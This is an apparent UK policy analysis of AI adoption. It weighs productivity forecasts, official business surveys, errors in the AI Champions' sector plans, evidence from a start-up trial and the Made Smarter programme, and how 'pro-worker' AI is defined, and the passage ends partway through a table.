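Economists' estimates of how much AI could raise total factor productivity over a decade range from below 1% to 35%, according to *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

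#### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Daron Acemoglu, whose framework the OECD economists adapted, expects AI to add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. He uses almost the same saving per task as they do, 27%, but his estimate is lower because he expects AI to reach less of the work. He counts only tasks for which he expects firms to find AI worth paying for, about 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. In the OECD's medium scenario, AI would reach an extra 34% of the work in IT services. Even in a sector where only a fifth of tasks are exposed to AI, it would reach 8%.

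Acemoglu's 2024 estimate now looks too low because the price of using AI has fallen quickly. Bellon and colleagues cite a decline of roughly 90% a year. Acemoglu is right that firms will not use AI for every task it could speed up, but lower prices make it worth paying for in many more tasks.

#### The IMF and BCG

Bellon and colleagues also use a 27% saving. They project that total factor productivity will rise by only 1.4% over ten years, but output by about 8%. Output rises more because firms buy more computing power and software as AI makes tasks cheaper to automate. Some of that money would go to foreign suppliers, so the output figure may overstate what Britain gains. The baseline is more a hopeful scenario than a forecast, because it depends on the government fixing problems with planning, energy costs and finance for growing companies.

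BCG estimates that AI adoption could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. It expects more adoption than the OECD does, with the share of firms using AI rising from 8% to 76% by 2036, but it assumes a saving of only 15% in sectors where it lacks good evidence. It also leaves out future improvements in AI. BCG's headline figure of up to £1 trillion looks much bigger than the government's £140 billion mainly because it adds up ten years of gains, while the government's figure is for one year.

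#### The official forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces the forecasts behind the Budget, is more cautious than the government's AI papers. In November 2025 it thought AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the last five, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, puts the boost at 0.2 percentage points a year by the medium term.

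Even if that boost applied in full every year from 2026 to 2030, it would add about 1% to GVA, or £28 billion, which is half the low end of the government's range. The OBR expects the larger gains to come after 2030, which probably explains much of the gap, though it stresses that the size and timing of the gains are very uncertain. Still, ministers are planning taxes and spending around a much smaller gain than the one they use to promote AI.

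Recent data give mixed evidence. The OBR found that output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3% a year between 2022 and 2024. Growth also sped up in professional and scientific services. These increases are consistent with AI starting to help. But growth also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less, and it was just 0.3% a year in finance, one of the sectors most exposed to AI.

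The productivity statistics are also uncertain. In September the Office for National Statistics changed how it estimates working hours, which raised its figure for annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%. That revision is three times as large as the AI effect the OBR projects. It could take years to find out which projection was closest.

### Would the plans raise adoption?

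None of these projections can show whether the AI Champions would speed up adoption. The OECD's three scenarios are based on the history of electricity, computers and phones, and its model doesn't include measures such as an advice service or a library of case studies. A country could end up in the rapid or the slow scenario whether or not it had AI Champions.

In the model's medium scenario, a 42-percentage-point rise in adoption adds 10.1% to output, or about 0.24% per point. In an economy the size forecast for 2030, each point would be worth nearly £7 billion a year, so a plan that raised adoption by a fraction of a point could easily repay its cost. These figures apply only to firms that use AI throughout their exposed work.

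The IMF paper comes closest to testing policies like the Champions'. Bellon and colleagues estimate that halving the uncertainty about regulation would add 1.7 percentage points to output after ten years. Halving the extra pay that AI specialists earn, by training or recruiting more of them, would add 1.6 points. Together the two policies would increase the gains from AI by two thirds. The paper also suggests that clearer rules would stay useful for longer than subsidies, because AI is getting cheaper anyway. This supports Sayed, Rees and Dhawan's emphasis on regulation and gives Davies a reason to keep her adoption grants temporary.

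The IMF economists assume that the policies work. They interpret a survey in which executives reported significant regulatory limits as meaning that uncertainty holds back 20% of potential adoption, then assume that reform removes half of the problem. Executives who complain about regulation might not adopt much more AI if the rules were clearer. The skills result is just as demanding, since it would require 43% more AI specialists by the tenth year. The government's training programme focuses on short introductory courses, which are unlikely to produce them.

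The UK government similarly assumes that those courses raise trained workers' output by 1%. With 10 million trained workers and average GVA of about £77,000 each, that gives over £7.5 billion a year. The 1% is a cautious guess, and the government says it will monitor the programme to measure the real return.

Projections of this kind also leave out who benefits. BCG acknowledges that its model does not cover jobs, wages or how firms and workers would share the gains, so a high GVA figure is not evidence that adoption would be pro-worker. To learn whether a plan raises adoption, the government would have to compare firms that received help with similar firms that did not.

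## Surveys of how many firms use AI and what stops them

In surveys from the past two years, the share of British firms using AI ranges from 16% to 71%. The results differ mostly because the researchers asked at different times, counted different firms and defined AI use differently. The Champions' plans quote several of these rates, and in November the government corrected figures in one of the plans.

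### The two official surveys

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the voluntary Business Insights and Conditions Survey (BICS) every two weeks. In the second half of June 2026, 38,637 businesses replied, or 26.7% of those asked. The survey lists technologies such as large language models and image processing, and the ONS counts a firm as using AI if it ticks at least one, however limited its use.

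BICS leaves out finance and insurance, energy generation and supply, farming, and publicly run health and education. It therefore gives no adoption rate for financial services or for much of clean energy, although both sectors have AI Champions. A separate Bank of England survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), covers finance.

BICS covers firms of every size, but ONS often leaves those with fewer than ten employees out of its main figures because of the way it weights the answers. Each answer is weighted by the number of firms it stands for. Very small firms make up most of the country's businesses, so one small firm's reply can have a large weight. Take an invented economy of 1,000 firms, 900 of them very small. If 30 very small firms and 50 larger ones reply, each small firm's answer stands for 30 firms and each larger firm's for two. If three small firms changed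 their minds about whether their accounting software counts as AI, the national rate would move by nine percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for three larger firms. Leaving out the smallest firms makes the figures steadier, but also higher, because larger firms use AI more.

The government's own AI adoption survey is smaller and more detailed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the first wave and describes the method in *AI Adoption Research* (2026). Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees and spoke to the person in charge of technology for about 20 minutes. They called more firms in industries where they expected to find AI, such as information and communication, then weighted the results to match the real mix of business sizes and sectors. DSIT acknowledges that this method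 misses shadow AI.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based, for the second wave, on 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026.

### From 16% to 32% in a year

The government published the second wave on 29 October 2026. It found that 32% of businesses used at least one AI technology, up from 16% a year earlier, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The other 2026 figures in the table come from an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company.

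| Position on AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses at least one AI technology | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to adopt AI | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Considers AI irrelevant to the business | 51% | 38% |

The rise is far too large to be chance in samples of 3,500. Firms' plans were also a poor guide to what they would do. Only 5% planned to adopt AI in 2025, so even if all of them went ahead, they would account for less than a third of the 16-point increase. Most of the new users must have been firms that had no plans to adopt AI or thought it was irrelevant to them.

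The Champions' plans cannot have caused any of this growth, because the interviews ended almost seven weeks before the first plans appeared. The 2026 results are better used as a baseline. Because adoption was already rising this quickly before the plans, a higher figure in 2027 would not show that they had worked.

BICS shows a similar trend over a longer period. Among firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The share was 28% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 49% among those with 250 or more. The two official surveys cover different firms, but in both, roughly a third now use AI.

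Surveys of senior executives produce much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms use AI. ONS gives the British figure from this research as 71%. An executive considering the whole company may say yes if a single team uses AI, and surveys that include more large firms also tend to find more use. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

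Workers also report more AI use than firms do. In ONS's survey of individuals in May and June 2026, 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education. Shadow AI probably explains some of the gap between this figure and the 35% of firms that report using AI. But the 55% includes people who use AI only for a course, and large firms, which use AI more, each employ far more people.

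About 36% of British workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis cited by the ONS. The share was higher in the United States, at 43%, and lower in France, Germany and Italy. Britain would have to overtake the United States to have the highest share in the G7.

### How much the firms use it

Most firms that have adopted AI use it lightly. In BICS, the average number of AI technologies used by each adopting firm rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 between September 2023 and June 2026, while the share of firms using AI nearly tripled. Counting technologies is a crude way to measure how much a firm uses AI, since a firm could rebuild its whole business around one language model. In June 2026 ONS therefore began asking firms how extensively they use AI.

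Among firms with ten or more employees, 35% use AI, but only 10% of those users said they used it extensively, so extensive users make up about 3.5% of firms that size. This figure fits the strict definition of adoption in the OECD projections better than the headline rate does.

Answers to the new question also suggest that very small firms are about as likely as large ones to use AI extensively. Among AI users with fewer than ten employees, 17% said their use was extensive, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Combined with the adoption rates, this means that nearly 5% of all very small firms and just over 4% of all large ones use AI extensively, even though large firms are much more likely to use AI at all. A two-person design studio can change how it works in a week, whereas a large company may need years. The comparison is tentative because the question is new and many large firms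 were unsure of the answer.

The government survey also found mostly simple uses. Administration was the most common, at 81% of firms that use AI or plan to, followed by marketing at 71%. Only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations, though Ingham does not specify whether that is a share of all businesses or only of AI users.

### Why the plans' rates cannot be ranked

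In the June versions of their plans, Davies put AI use at 51% of creative businesses, Hallett at 48.4% in life sciences, and Gallagher at 39% in the digital sector. It would be odd if digital companies really used AI less than creative and life sciences companies, so the figures may not be comparable.

Gallagher's figure comes from BICS in December 2025, when 25% of all firms used AI. Davies compared her 51% with 33% of all firms and gave no date beside the figures. The two national rates probably count different firms. Most businesses are very small, and about 24% of very small firms used AI in 2025, so Gallagher's 25% seems to include them. Davies's 33% is close to the ONS rate for firms with ten or more employees. If her figures cover only those firms, her sector's rate looks higher partly because it leaves out the smallest firms and partly because it is more recent.

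Comparing each sector with its own national figure removes some of this distortion. On this measure the two sectors were almost equal, with creative firms 1.55 times as likely as the average firm to use AI and digital firms 1.56 times as likely.

Both sectors include software companies, which makes this less surprising. In Davies's June figures, AI use was 60% in IT, software and computer services, 53% in design and designer fashion, 44% in film, television, video and photography, and 22% in music, performing and visual arts. Software companies therefore raise the creative average a lot. Davies's own field, music, was in the group with the lowest rate, well below the average for all businesses.

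Gallagher's sector is also hard to define. She used standard industry codes as a stand-in, but these fit new technologies badly. For example, a quantum computing start-up might be classed under scientific research and so left out of the figure. DSIT was still working on a better definition, so Gallagher calls her rate indicative.

Hallett's figure of 48.4% is stated more precisely than a survey of a small sector can usually justify. If 200 life sciences firms had answered, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, enough to put the sector ahead of the creative industries or close to the digital sector.

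### The correction of 16 November

The correction to the creative industries plan replaces the June figures, so the corrected plan is the one to quote for Davies's adoption and barrier rates. The June version is still instructive because some of its figures could not all have been true of the creative industries.

Davies wrote that 44% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, as did about 24% of micro-businesses, which have fewer than ten. A sector's average cannot be higher than the rate in every size group. Medium-sized firms with very high rates could have raised the average a little, but there are too few of them to raise it to 51%. If nine in ten creative businesses were micro-businesses and 24% of those used AI, the sector's rate would be only 32% even if every other firm used it.

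The size figures almost certainly describe the whole economy. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated adoption by firm size from BICS across all the industries it covers. They found 24.3% for firms with up to nine employees and 44.4% for those with 250 or more, which match Davies's figures after rounding. Adoption in the three groups in between ranged from 27.2% to 38.2%. The June plan presented the figures under the heading "Adoption by business size", with no note that they were not specific to creative firms.

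The mistake affects Davies's argument as well as her arithmetic, because she wants extra help for small creative businesses partly on the grounds that they are behind in adopting AI. Small firms across the economy clearly are behind, but the June figures could not show how far this is true of creative firms. The gap might be narrower among them, since many small studios consist entirely of people who work on computers all day.

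### What firms report about costs and productivity

Half of the AI users in the 2026 government survey reported a modest increase in productivity. AI had reduced costs for 24% and raised them for 9%, while 64% had seen no immediate financial effect.

The share of AI users reporting higher productivity was slightly larger in 2025, at 56%. The later share may be lower because newer users have had less time to benefit, or the difference may be mostly chance, as only around 650 firms in the 2025 survey had adopted AI. Because adoption doubled, the share of all firms reporting a gain still rose, from about 9% to 16%. In 2025, 77% of users had seen no change in revenue and 12% had seen an increase.

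These are opinions, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) describes them as "self-reported". The wording of the questions makes a big difference. In 2025, 75% of users mentioned better workforce productivity when interviewers asked about the effects of AI in general, but the figure was the 56% already mentioned when they asked whether employees' overall productivity had increased. The respondents were also in charge of technology, and some had presumably chosen the tools they were judging.

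Executives were much less positive in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, where nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. This does not necessarily contradict the government survey. In 2025, an average of 30% of staff in firms with AI were using it. If each of them saved half an hour in a 37.5-hour week, the firm would save 0.4% of its working time. The head of technology could truthfully report that gain, but the chief executive would be unlikely to notice it in the accounts.

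The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly 0.5% a year, towards the bottom of the OECD's range for Britain. They had seen little effect from AI when they made this forecast, although it has improved a great deal since many of them started using it.

### Why one survey finds so many more barriers

The two official surveys seem to disagree wildly about what holds firms back.

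| Survey | Firms in the percentage | Barrier | Share citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 2026 | Firms planning to use AI | Limited skills, expertise or understanding of uses | 78% |
| Government, 2026 | Firms using AI | Limited skills, expertise or understanding of uses | 67% |
| Government, 2026 | Firms not using AI | No clear business case or proven return | 65% |
| BICS, June 2026 | Firms with 100–249 employees | Lack of expertise | About 18% |
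| BICS, in Davies's June plan | Creative businesses | Lack of trust in the product's safety or transparency | 10.1% |
| BICS, in Davies's June plan | All businesses | Lack of trust in the product's safety or transparency | 5.7% |

Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from how they ask about barriers and report the answers. BICS asks whether anything has prevented or delayed the adoption of AI in the last three months. The total includes firms that say nothing has (41% of those with ten or more employees in June 2026) and firms that say they have not tried to use AI, which lowers the percentage for every barrier. The government survey reports barriers separately for firms that use AI, firms that plan to and the rest. It also combines skills, expertise and understanding of uses into one category, whereas BICS lists expertise and the difficulty of finding a use separately, so each gets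 a smaller share.

Suppose 100 firms answer the BICS question. Of these, 41 say nothing has delayed them, 35 have not tried AI or are unsure, and 24 name a barrier. If ten of those 24 name lack of trust, the published figure is 10%, but the share among firms that name a barrier is 42%. The 10% figure is better for judging how many firms a policy could help, and the 42% figure for deciding what help to offer firms that face barriers.

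A high rate of reported barriers can also mean that firms are trying to adopt AI. In BICS, about 62% of firms that lacked expertise were training their staff to use AI, compared with about 26% of firms that reported no barriers. Firms often discover what they lack only when they try AI, so creative businesses may mention lack of trust more often than other firms partly because more of them have tried it.

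The barriers to AI that firms face most often can differ from those they consider most serious. In the government's 2025 survey, the most common barriers were seeing no need for AI and lacking skills. But of the firms with ethical concerns, 80% called them significant, the highest share for any barrier. High costs followed at 76% and unclear regulation at 72%. Each percentage covers only the firms facing that barrier, so if ten firms in a hundred had ethical concerns, the 80% would represent eight firms.

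Firms may also be poor judges of their own weaknesses, since few managers will tell an interviewer that they manage badly. Coyle and colleagues avoided this problem by using an ONS survey that scores firms on practices such as setting targets and dealing with underperformance. Firms with better scores in 2020 were more likely to be using AI in 2023. After allowing for size, industry, age, region and productivity, the researchers found that firms scoring 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 were about 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to use AI. The link was stronger for AI than for the other technologies they studied, such as cloud computing and robotics. AI use in 2023 cannot have caused the 2020 scores, but something else, such as an ambitious owner, might explain both.

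Their data also support Dungey's complaint about pilots that don't lead to adoption. In 2023, 9.2% of the firms had tested AI without going on to use it, slightly more than the 8.6% that were using it.

### Do the plans address the main barriers?

The plans deal best with the lack of a clear business case. Dungey's pathway begins with finding a worthwhile use, and its pilot stage ends with evidence from the firm's own machines. Gallagher's library and Sayed's digital twin of a business are meant to show more cheaply whether AI is worth adopting. But most users have seen no effect on their costs, so some firms that see no business case may be right, and a useful adviser would sometimes tell a firm to wait.

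Nearly all the plans include training, which fits how high a lack of skills ranks among the barriers to adoption. In June 2026 only 11% of firms with ten or more employees had given AI training to more than half of their staff. But general courses will not necessarily show managers where AI would be useful in their own company, and the research on management suggests that not knowing this is a large part of the problem. Dungey's training for managers and Gallagher's guidance on introducing AI into everyday work address this more directly.

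Lack of trust was the most common barrier in BICS for both creative and digital firms. Both Champions take it seriously, but their remedies are slow. Davies relies largely on the government's delayed copyright measures, and Gallagher relies on an assurance profession that does not yet certify anyone. Cost was the second most common barrier for digital firms in March 2026, yet Gallagher, unlike Davies, asks for no grants. That seems reasonable, since digital firms already know how to buy software.

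The emphasis on regulation in the plans for professional and financial services is harder to check. Few firms in BICS mention regulation, but BICS leaves out finance, and the 2025 government survey suggests that regulation is a serious problem for the firms it affects. This favours helping particular firms with particular products, for example through the advisory AI Growth Lab, over a general campaign to simplify the rules.

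Most of the firms furthest from using AI are outside the plans. In 2025, between 86% and 90% of businesses in construction, retail and distribution, hotels and catering, and transport and storage neither used AI nor planned to. These industries are not Industrial Strategy sectors and have no Champions. Focusing on sectors where AI can do more may well be the best way to raise productivity. But if ministers judge "fastest adopter" by the number of firms using AI, much of the room for growth is in these four industries.

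## Trials and case studies of firms that adopted AI

The strongest evidence in any of the plans is a randomised trial of 515 start-ups, which Gallagher cites to support her library of AI use cases. Start-ups that studied how other companies use AI found 44% more uses for it than the control group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Support programmes for established British firms have weaker results, and the plans' own company examples contain few figures that another firm could use.

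### The trial of 515 start-ups

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether firms gain little from AI because they don't know where to use it. The researchers ran their trial in the AI Founder Sprint, an online start-up programme at the business school INSEAD. They sorted firms by continent, commercial progress and existing use of AI, then randomly assigned them to two groups so that the groups would start out alike on those measures.

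Every firm received about $25,000 of computing credits and software, plus three hours of technical training a week, according to a summary of the paper by Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. The groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control firms learned general business skills, such as identifying their customers, while the 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, including one that automated all eight steps of collecting money from customers.

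| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 2.7 more per firm (44%) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points higher (18%) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | $220,000 less (39.5%) |
| Demand for workers | No change |

#### How solid the revenue figure is

Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, on the day the programme began. The three main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of commercial progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome, so the revenue result of 1.9 deserves less weight than the 44%. The paper is dated 30 March 2026, too early to include the six-month survival result.

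The revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of firms, so the 1.9 figure probably does not describe a typical participant. In an invented example with two groups of 100 start-ups, 90 firms in each group earn $1,000 apiece. The other ten earn $20,000 each in the control group and $46,000 each in the treated group. The treated group's total revenue is 1.9 times as high ($550,000 against $290,000), although 90 of its firms gained nothing. The real pattern was less extreme, since Buteau reports some benefit at all levels. Neither the paper's abstract nor the summary in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives a margin of error, which is probably wide because a few firms affect the result so much.

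Only about a third of the firms had any revenue at the beginning, and one went from zero to $40,000 during the ten weeks. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides uses the paper's charts to put the share of firms with revenue at 46.6% in the treated group and 48.1% in the control group. If this reading is right, the workshops helped some firms sell more but did not help more firms start earning, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers.

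The firms reported their own progress each week. Treated founders had spent weeks hearing about uses of AI, so they may have been more likely to list their own. Two people independently checked every claimed use and removed duplicates, which would correct inflated lists from treated firms but not recover uses that control firms left out.

The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. At that rate, 2.7 extra uses would multiply revenue by about 1.9, which would account for the entire gain. But this estimate is valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by helping founders find more uses for AI. One of the case studies described how a company made its service more like a software product, and a founder could profit from that idea without finding more uses for AI, so an SME should not expect each additional use to raise its revenue by 26%.

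### Would an established British firm gain as much?

Larger, established firms would probably not match the revenue growth of the start-ups in the trial. A start-up that earns £500 a month can double its income with one good customer, whereas a firm with a turnover of £3 million would need another £2.7 million of sales to match the trial's result. Start-ups also have few old systems or routines to change. In American research summarised by MIT Sloan, older firms suffered the largest short-term losses after adopting AI, partly because they struggled to keep up practices such as monitoring production targets.

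The treated firms also got more intensive help than a library of case studies would give a small accountancy firm. They attended weekly workshops, where they were encouraged to rethink their whole business, and they already had free software and technical training. All the start-ups had applied to an AI programme, so they were also keener than most firms.

The increase in AI uses is more likely to carry over to established firms, because their managers also have trouble seeing where AI would help, and an example from a similar business could give them ideas. The trial is therefore a good reason to build and test Gallagher's library, but a poor basis for predicting how much the library would increase sales.

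*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AI itself can raise sales in an established business. It reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. The retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including customer service, advertising and matching shoppers with products. Sales rose mainly because more visitors bought something, and much less because they bought more at a time.

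These experiments tested the technology, whereas the Champions mostly propose advice, training and examples. A retailer of that size already has the data and staff to make AI work, but a smaller online shop could copy the method by showing an AI assistant to a random half of its visitors and comparing how many in each half buy something.

### Made Smarter

Dungey would build on Made Smarter, which began in the North West in 2018 and later spread to five English regions. It gives small manufacturers impartial advice, a plan for adopting digital technology, leadership training and matched grants of up to £20,000. Most of this support was for digital technology in general, such as production software and robots, so the scheme's results are only indirect evidence about AI. They are also a poor guide to BridgeAI, the other scheme Dungey would use.

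#### What the comparisons found

*Made Smarter Adoption Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett, 2025), produced with the research company Ipsos for the government, linked the records of 2,402 firms to official business data and compared participants with three groups.

| Comparison group | Effect on turnover | Effect on jobs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of similar size, sector and past performance | 16.3% higher | 12.5% higher | Participants were already growing faster |
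| Firms that signed up but left before receiving substantial help | None that was statistically significant | None that was statistically significant | Some left because the programme did not suit them |
| Firms that joined in later years | None that was statistically significant | None that was statistically significant | Early and late joiners may differ |

The choice of comparison group matters because ambitious firms are more likely to ask for help and may grow faster even without it. Suppose turnover grew by 15% at participating firms, 5% at similar manufacturers, and 14% at firms that signed up but left. The programme's estimated effect would be ten percentage points when measured against similar manufacturers, but only one when measured against the firms that left, because their owners had also been ambitious enough to apply.

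The technical annex to Ipsos' *MSA programme Evaluation* cites Growth Vouchers, a British scheme of subsidised business advice that researchers tested in a large randomised trial. The trial showed that comparisons with similar-looking firms greatly exaggerate how large the benefits are and how long they last. An earlier evaluation of Made Smarter's North West pilot used that kind of comparison, so the gains it found, 6.5% more turnover and 3.9% more jobs, now look doubtful.

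Made Smarter may still have had a modest benefit that was too small to detect among firms whose sales vary a lot from year to year, and new equipment may take years to pay off. The evaluators found that output per worker was 38% to 51% higher in the third year after firms joined, but fewer than 10% of the firms had reached that year. They considered the estimate implausible because it would mean over £1 billion of extra gross value added from a programme that cost £19.8 million.

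#### What the firms reported

Participants were more positive when interviewers asked them directly. Of those who answered, 40% said the programme had raised their productivity and 32% said it had raised their turnover. Among firms that adopted new technology afterwards, 69% reported better production planning. However, fewer than one in five firms responded to either round of the survey, and satisfied firms may have been more willing to talk.

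In the same survey, however, participants' average turnover grew by 2.2%, compared with 8.6% for firms that signed up but left. The participants were much larger on average, so this is not a fair test of the programme either, but it shows why firms' opinions of a scheme cannot replace measuring its results.

Supporters of Made Smarter tend to quote firms' opinions. In an earlier study promoted by CIIP, a policy research group at Cambridge, 97% of firms that adopted digital technology reported benefits, but that figure excludes firms that adopted nothing. Made Smarter also forecasts £242 million of extra gross value added, 1,550 new jobs and a return of £8 for every £1 of public money. The jobs forecast is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that found no significant effect on employment in its best comparisons.

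#### Lessons for the manufacturing plan

The programme seems to have helped most the firms that knew least about digital technology. Participants increased their yearly spending on digital training from £2,600 to almost £25,000. More advanced firms often found the advice too basic, and many would have invested anyway, but more slowly. This suggests that Dungey should aim his front door at beginners and judge it partly by whether they make more progress than they would have without it.

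Some firms had trouble finding an adviser who understood AI. Barrett recommends a national pool of specialists, which would fit well with a single national contact point. The evaluation also suggests that small grants may do little for big projects. The firms with investment data were larger than most participants, and their capital spending averaged £2.8 million in 2022, so a £20,000 grant was less than 1% of it. The grant would matter more to a firm like the valve maker, whose whole system costs £40,000.

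Made Smarter now has a toolkit built around Scan, Pilot, Scale, with a foreword by Dungey. Made Smarter's *AI Adoption in Manufacturing* advises most small firms to start with office tasks such as quotes and reports, where a trial is cheap and easy to reverse, before using AI on machines. The advice is sensible, but the evaluation's official data end in 2023, so they cannot show whether the pathway works.

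### The companies in the plans

Davies and Gallagher illustrate their plans with companies that already use AI. Davies attributes Framestore's figures to the company, and the other companies presumably supplied theirs too. Neither plan mentions an independent check of the figures.

| Company | Figure in the plan | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Aardman, an animation studio | AI completes 70–80% of the work in one post-production process | How long the process used to take, and how long staff spend checking the results |
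| Framestore, a visual effects studio | Early projects break even within two months; fully deployed ones are worth at least £1 million per project | Which costs it counted, and what happened to projects that never reached full use |
| Revolution Software, a games studio | None for savings | Time and money saved |
| Arm, a chip designer | About 70% of engineers regularly use a coding assistant | Any change in the speed or quality of their work |
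| Vodafone, with the data company Quantexa | None | Cost, time saved and effect on sales |
| Virgin Media O2, a telecoms company | Over a billion suspected scam and spam calls identified | How many of those calls were genuine |

Aardman's AI tool finds and repairs faulty frames so that animators don't have to shoot the sequence again. It completes 70–80% of that work, but how much time this saves depends on the size of the job. If the repairs take up 5% of post-production time, automating three-quarters of them saves less than 4%. Davies reports that staff had mixed feelings about AI and that the studio responded by encouraging open debate.

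Framestore's figures are the closest to a business case, but they cover selected projects. If a studio spent £300,000 on each of five AI projects and only one reached full use, earning £1 million, that project would show a £700,000 profit while the studio lost £500,000 overall. Framestore may have done far better than this, but a reader cannot tell without knowing about its other projects. Framestore also employs its own AI experts and creative technologists, whom a ten-person studio could not afford.

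Revolution Software is the most informative example, even without financial figures, because Davies explains where the technology failed. The AI could not draw heads or hands correctly, so the developers used it only where it worked. They also had several thousand drawings of the main character to train it on. Another studio would need plenty of its own artwork and should allow time for corrections, although newer tools may well draw hands better.

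Arm's 70% figure measures only the use of AI. Gallagher writes that the company has seen "clear productivity gains" but does not say how large they are. Vodafone's staff can now find customer information more quickly in one place, but this may be due as much to tidying up the data as to AI.

Gallagher includes one company that struggled at first, Fuzzy Labs, an AI consultancy in Manchester. Its engineers hesitated to use AI tools because they worried about quality and losing their own skills. Managers gave them time to experiment together, and the engineers now use coding assistants routinely. The example is helpful for showing how a firm overcame reluctance, but none of the companies gave up on AI, although many British firms have tested it without going on to use it.

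Davies warns that writing prompts and correcting mistakes can take up much of the time AI saves, and that firms may struggle to tell real efficiency from "displaced effort". Her toolkit could address this by asking every featured company how many hours a task took before and after it adopted AI, including time spent on corrections.

### What has been tested

Of the Champions' proposals, structured case studies have the strongest evidence behind them, at least for start-ups. Researchers have also tested business advice, through Growth Vouchers and the Made Smarter evaluation, but neither tested advice on AI. Dungey's front door and Davies's vouchers for expert advice would each need their own evaluation.

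The start-up trial does not show that firms benefit from peer learning, although Gallagher cites it alongside an OECD paper that recommends networks and events where firms learn from each other. Both groups in the trial had weekly group meetings and access to mentors, so contact with other founders cannot explain the difference between them. The treated firms learned from carefully chosen examples. Davies's roundtables and roadshows may also work, but the trial is not evidence that they do.

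There appears to be no comparable test of lighthouse factories or sector-wide frameworks. A public framework is hard to test because firms in the comparison group can read it too. The government could still offer a random half of interested firms a few hours of help applying it, then see whether they used AI more than the rest.

#### How to test a lighthouse factory

Lighthouse factories suit a randomised trial because they could not host every interested firm at once. A trial with invented numbers might work like this:

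1. Officials invite manufacturers with 10 to 249 employees to apply for a visit and follow-up workshops. Suppose 1,200 firms apply for 600 places.
2. Researchers sort the firms by size, industry and current use of AI, then choose 600 at random. The other 600 get the usual advice and wait until the trial ends for a visit.
3. Before the first visit, the researchers publish their main outcome, such as whether a firm regularly uses AI in production one year later. Engineers who don't know which firms went on a visit check the answers.
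4. The researchers compare all 600 chosen firms with all 600 others, including firms that never turned up or later gave up on AI. If they counted only the firms that finished, the keenest ones would make the scheme look better than it was.
5. They follow both groups in official records for at least three years, because new equipment may pay off slowly.

If 20% of the waiting firms and 27% of the chosen ones were using AI in production after a year, a trial of this size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 firms in each group, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a real gain of seven points.

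Turnover would be a poor main outcome because it depends on so much else. If firms' growth typically differed from the average by 40 percentage points, detecting a 2% gain in turnover would take over 6,000 firms in each group. The researchers should still record it, along with jobs, hourly pay and firm survival. The *HtGM Phase 1 Annex F econometric analysis technical annex* already uses these measures to evaluate Help to Grow: Management, a government-backed course for small business leaders.

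The main practical problem is that waiting firms might learn from the visiting firms, especially if they supply the same large manufacturer. Researchers could reduce this by assigning each supply chain to a single group, but they would then need more firms. Dungey already wants evidence before his programme moves between phases, so the best time to start such a trial would be when the first lighthouse sites open.

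## What "pro-worker" means and what employment data show

A firm can earn more from AI while its workers lose out, so a trial that finds higher revenue does not show that adoption is "pro-worker". Ministers call their whole programme "pro-worker". Three economists who have tried to define the term use a stricter test than the Champions do, and much of what the plans promise workers would not clearly pass it.

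### What the economists mean by pro-worker

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if people need it and few have it. In the United States, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, whereas a controller needs years of training.

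They sort new technologies into five types, mostly with examples from an electrician's work.

| Type of technology | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Unclear |
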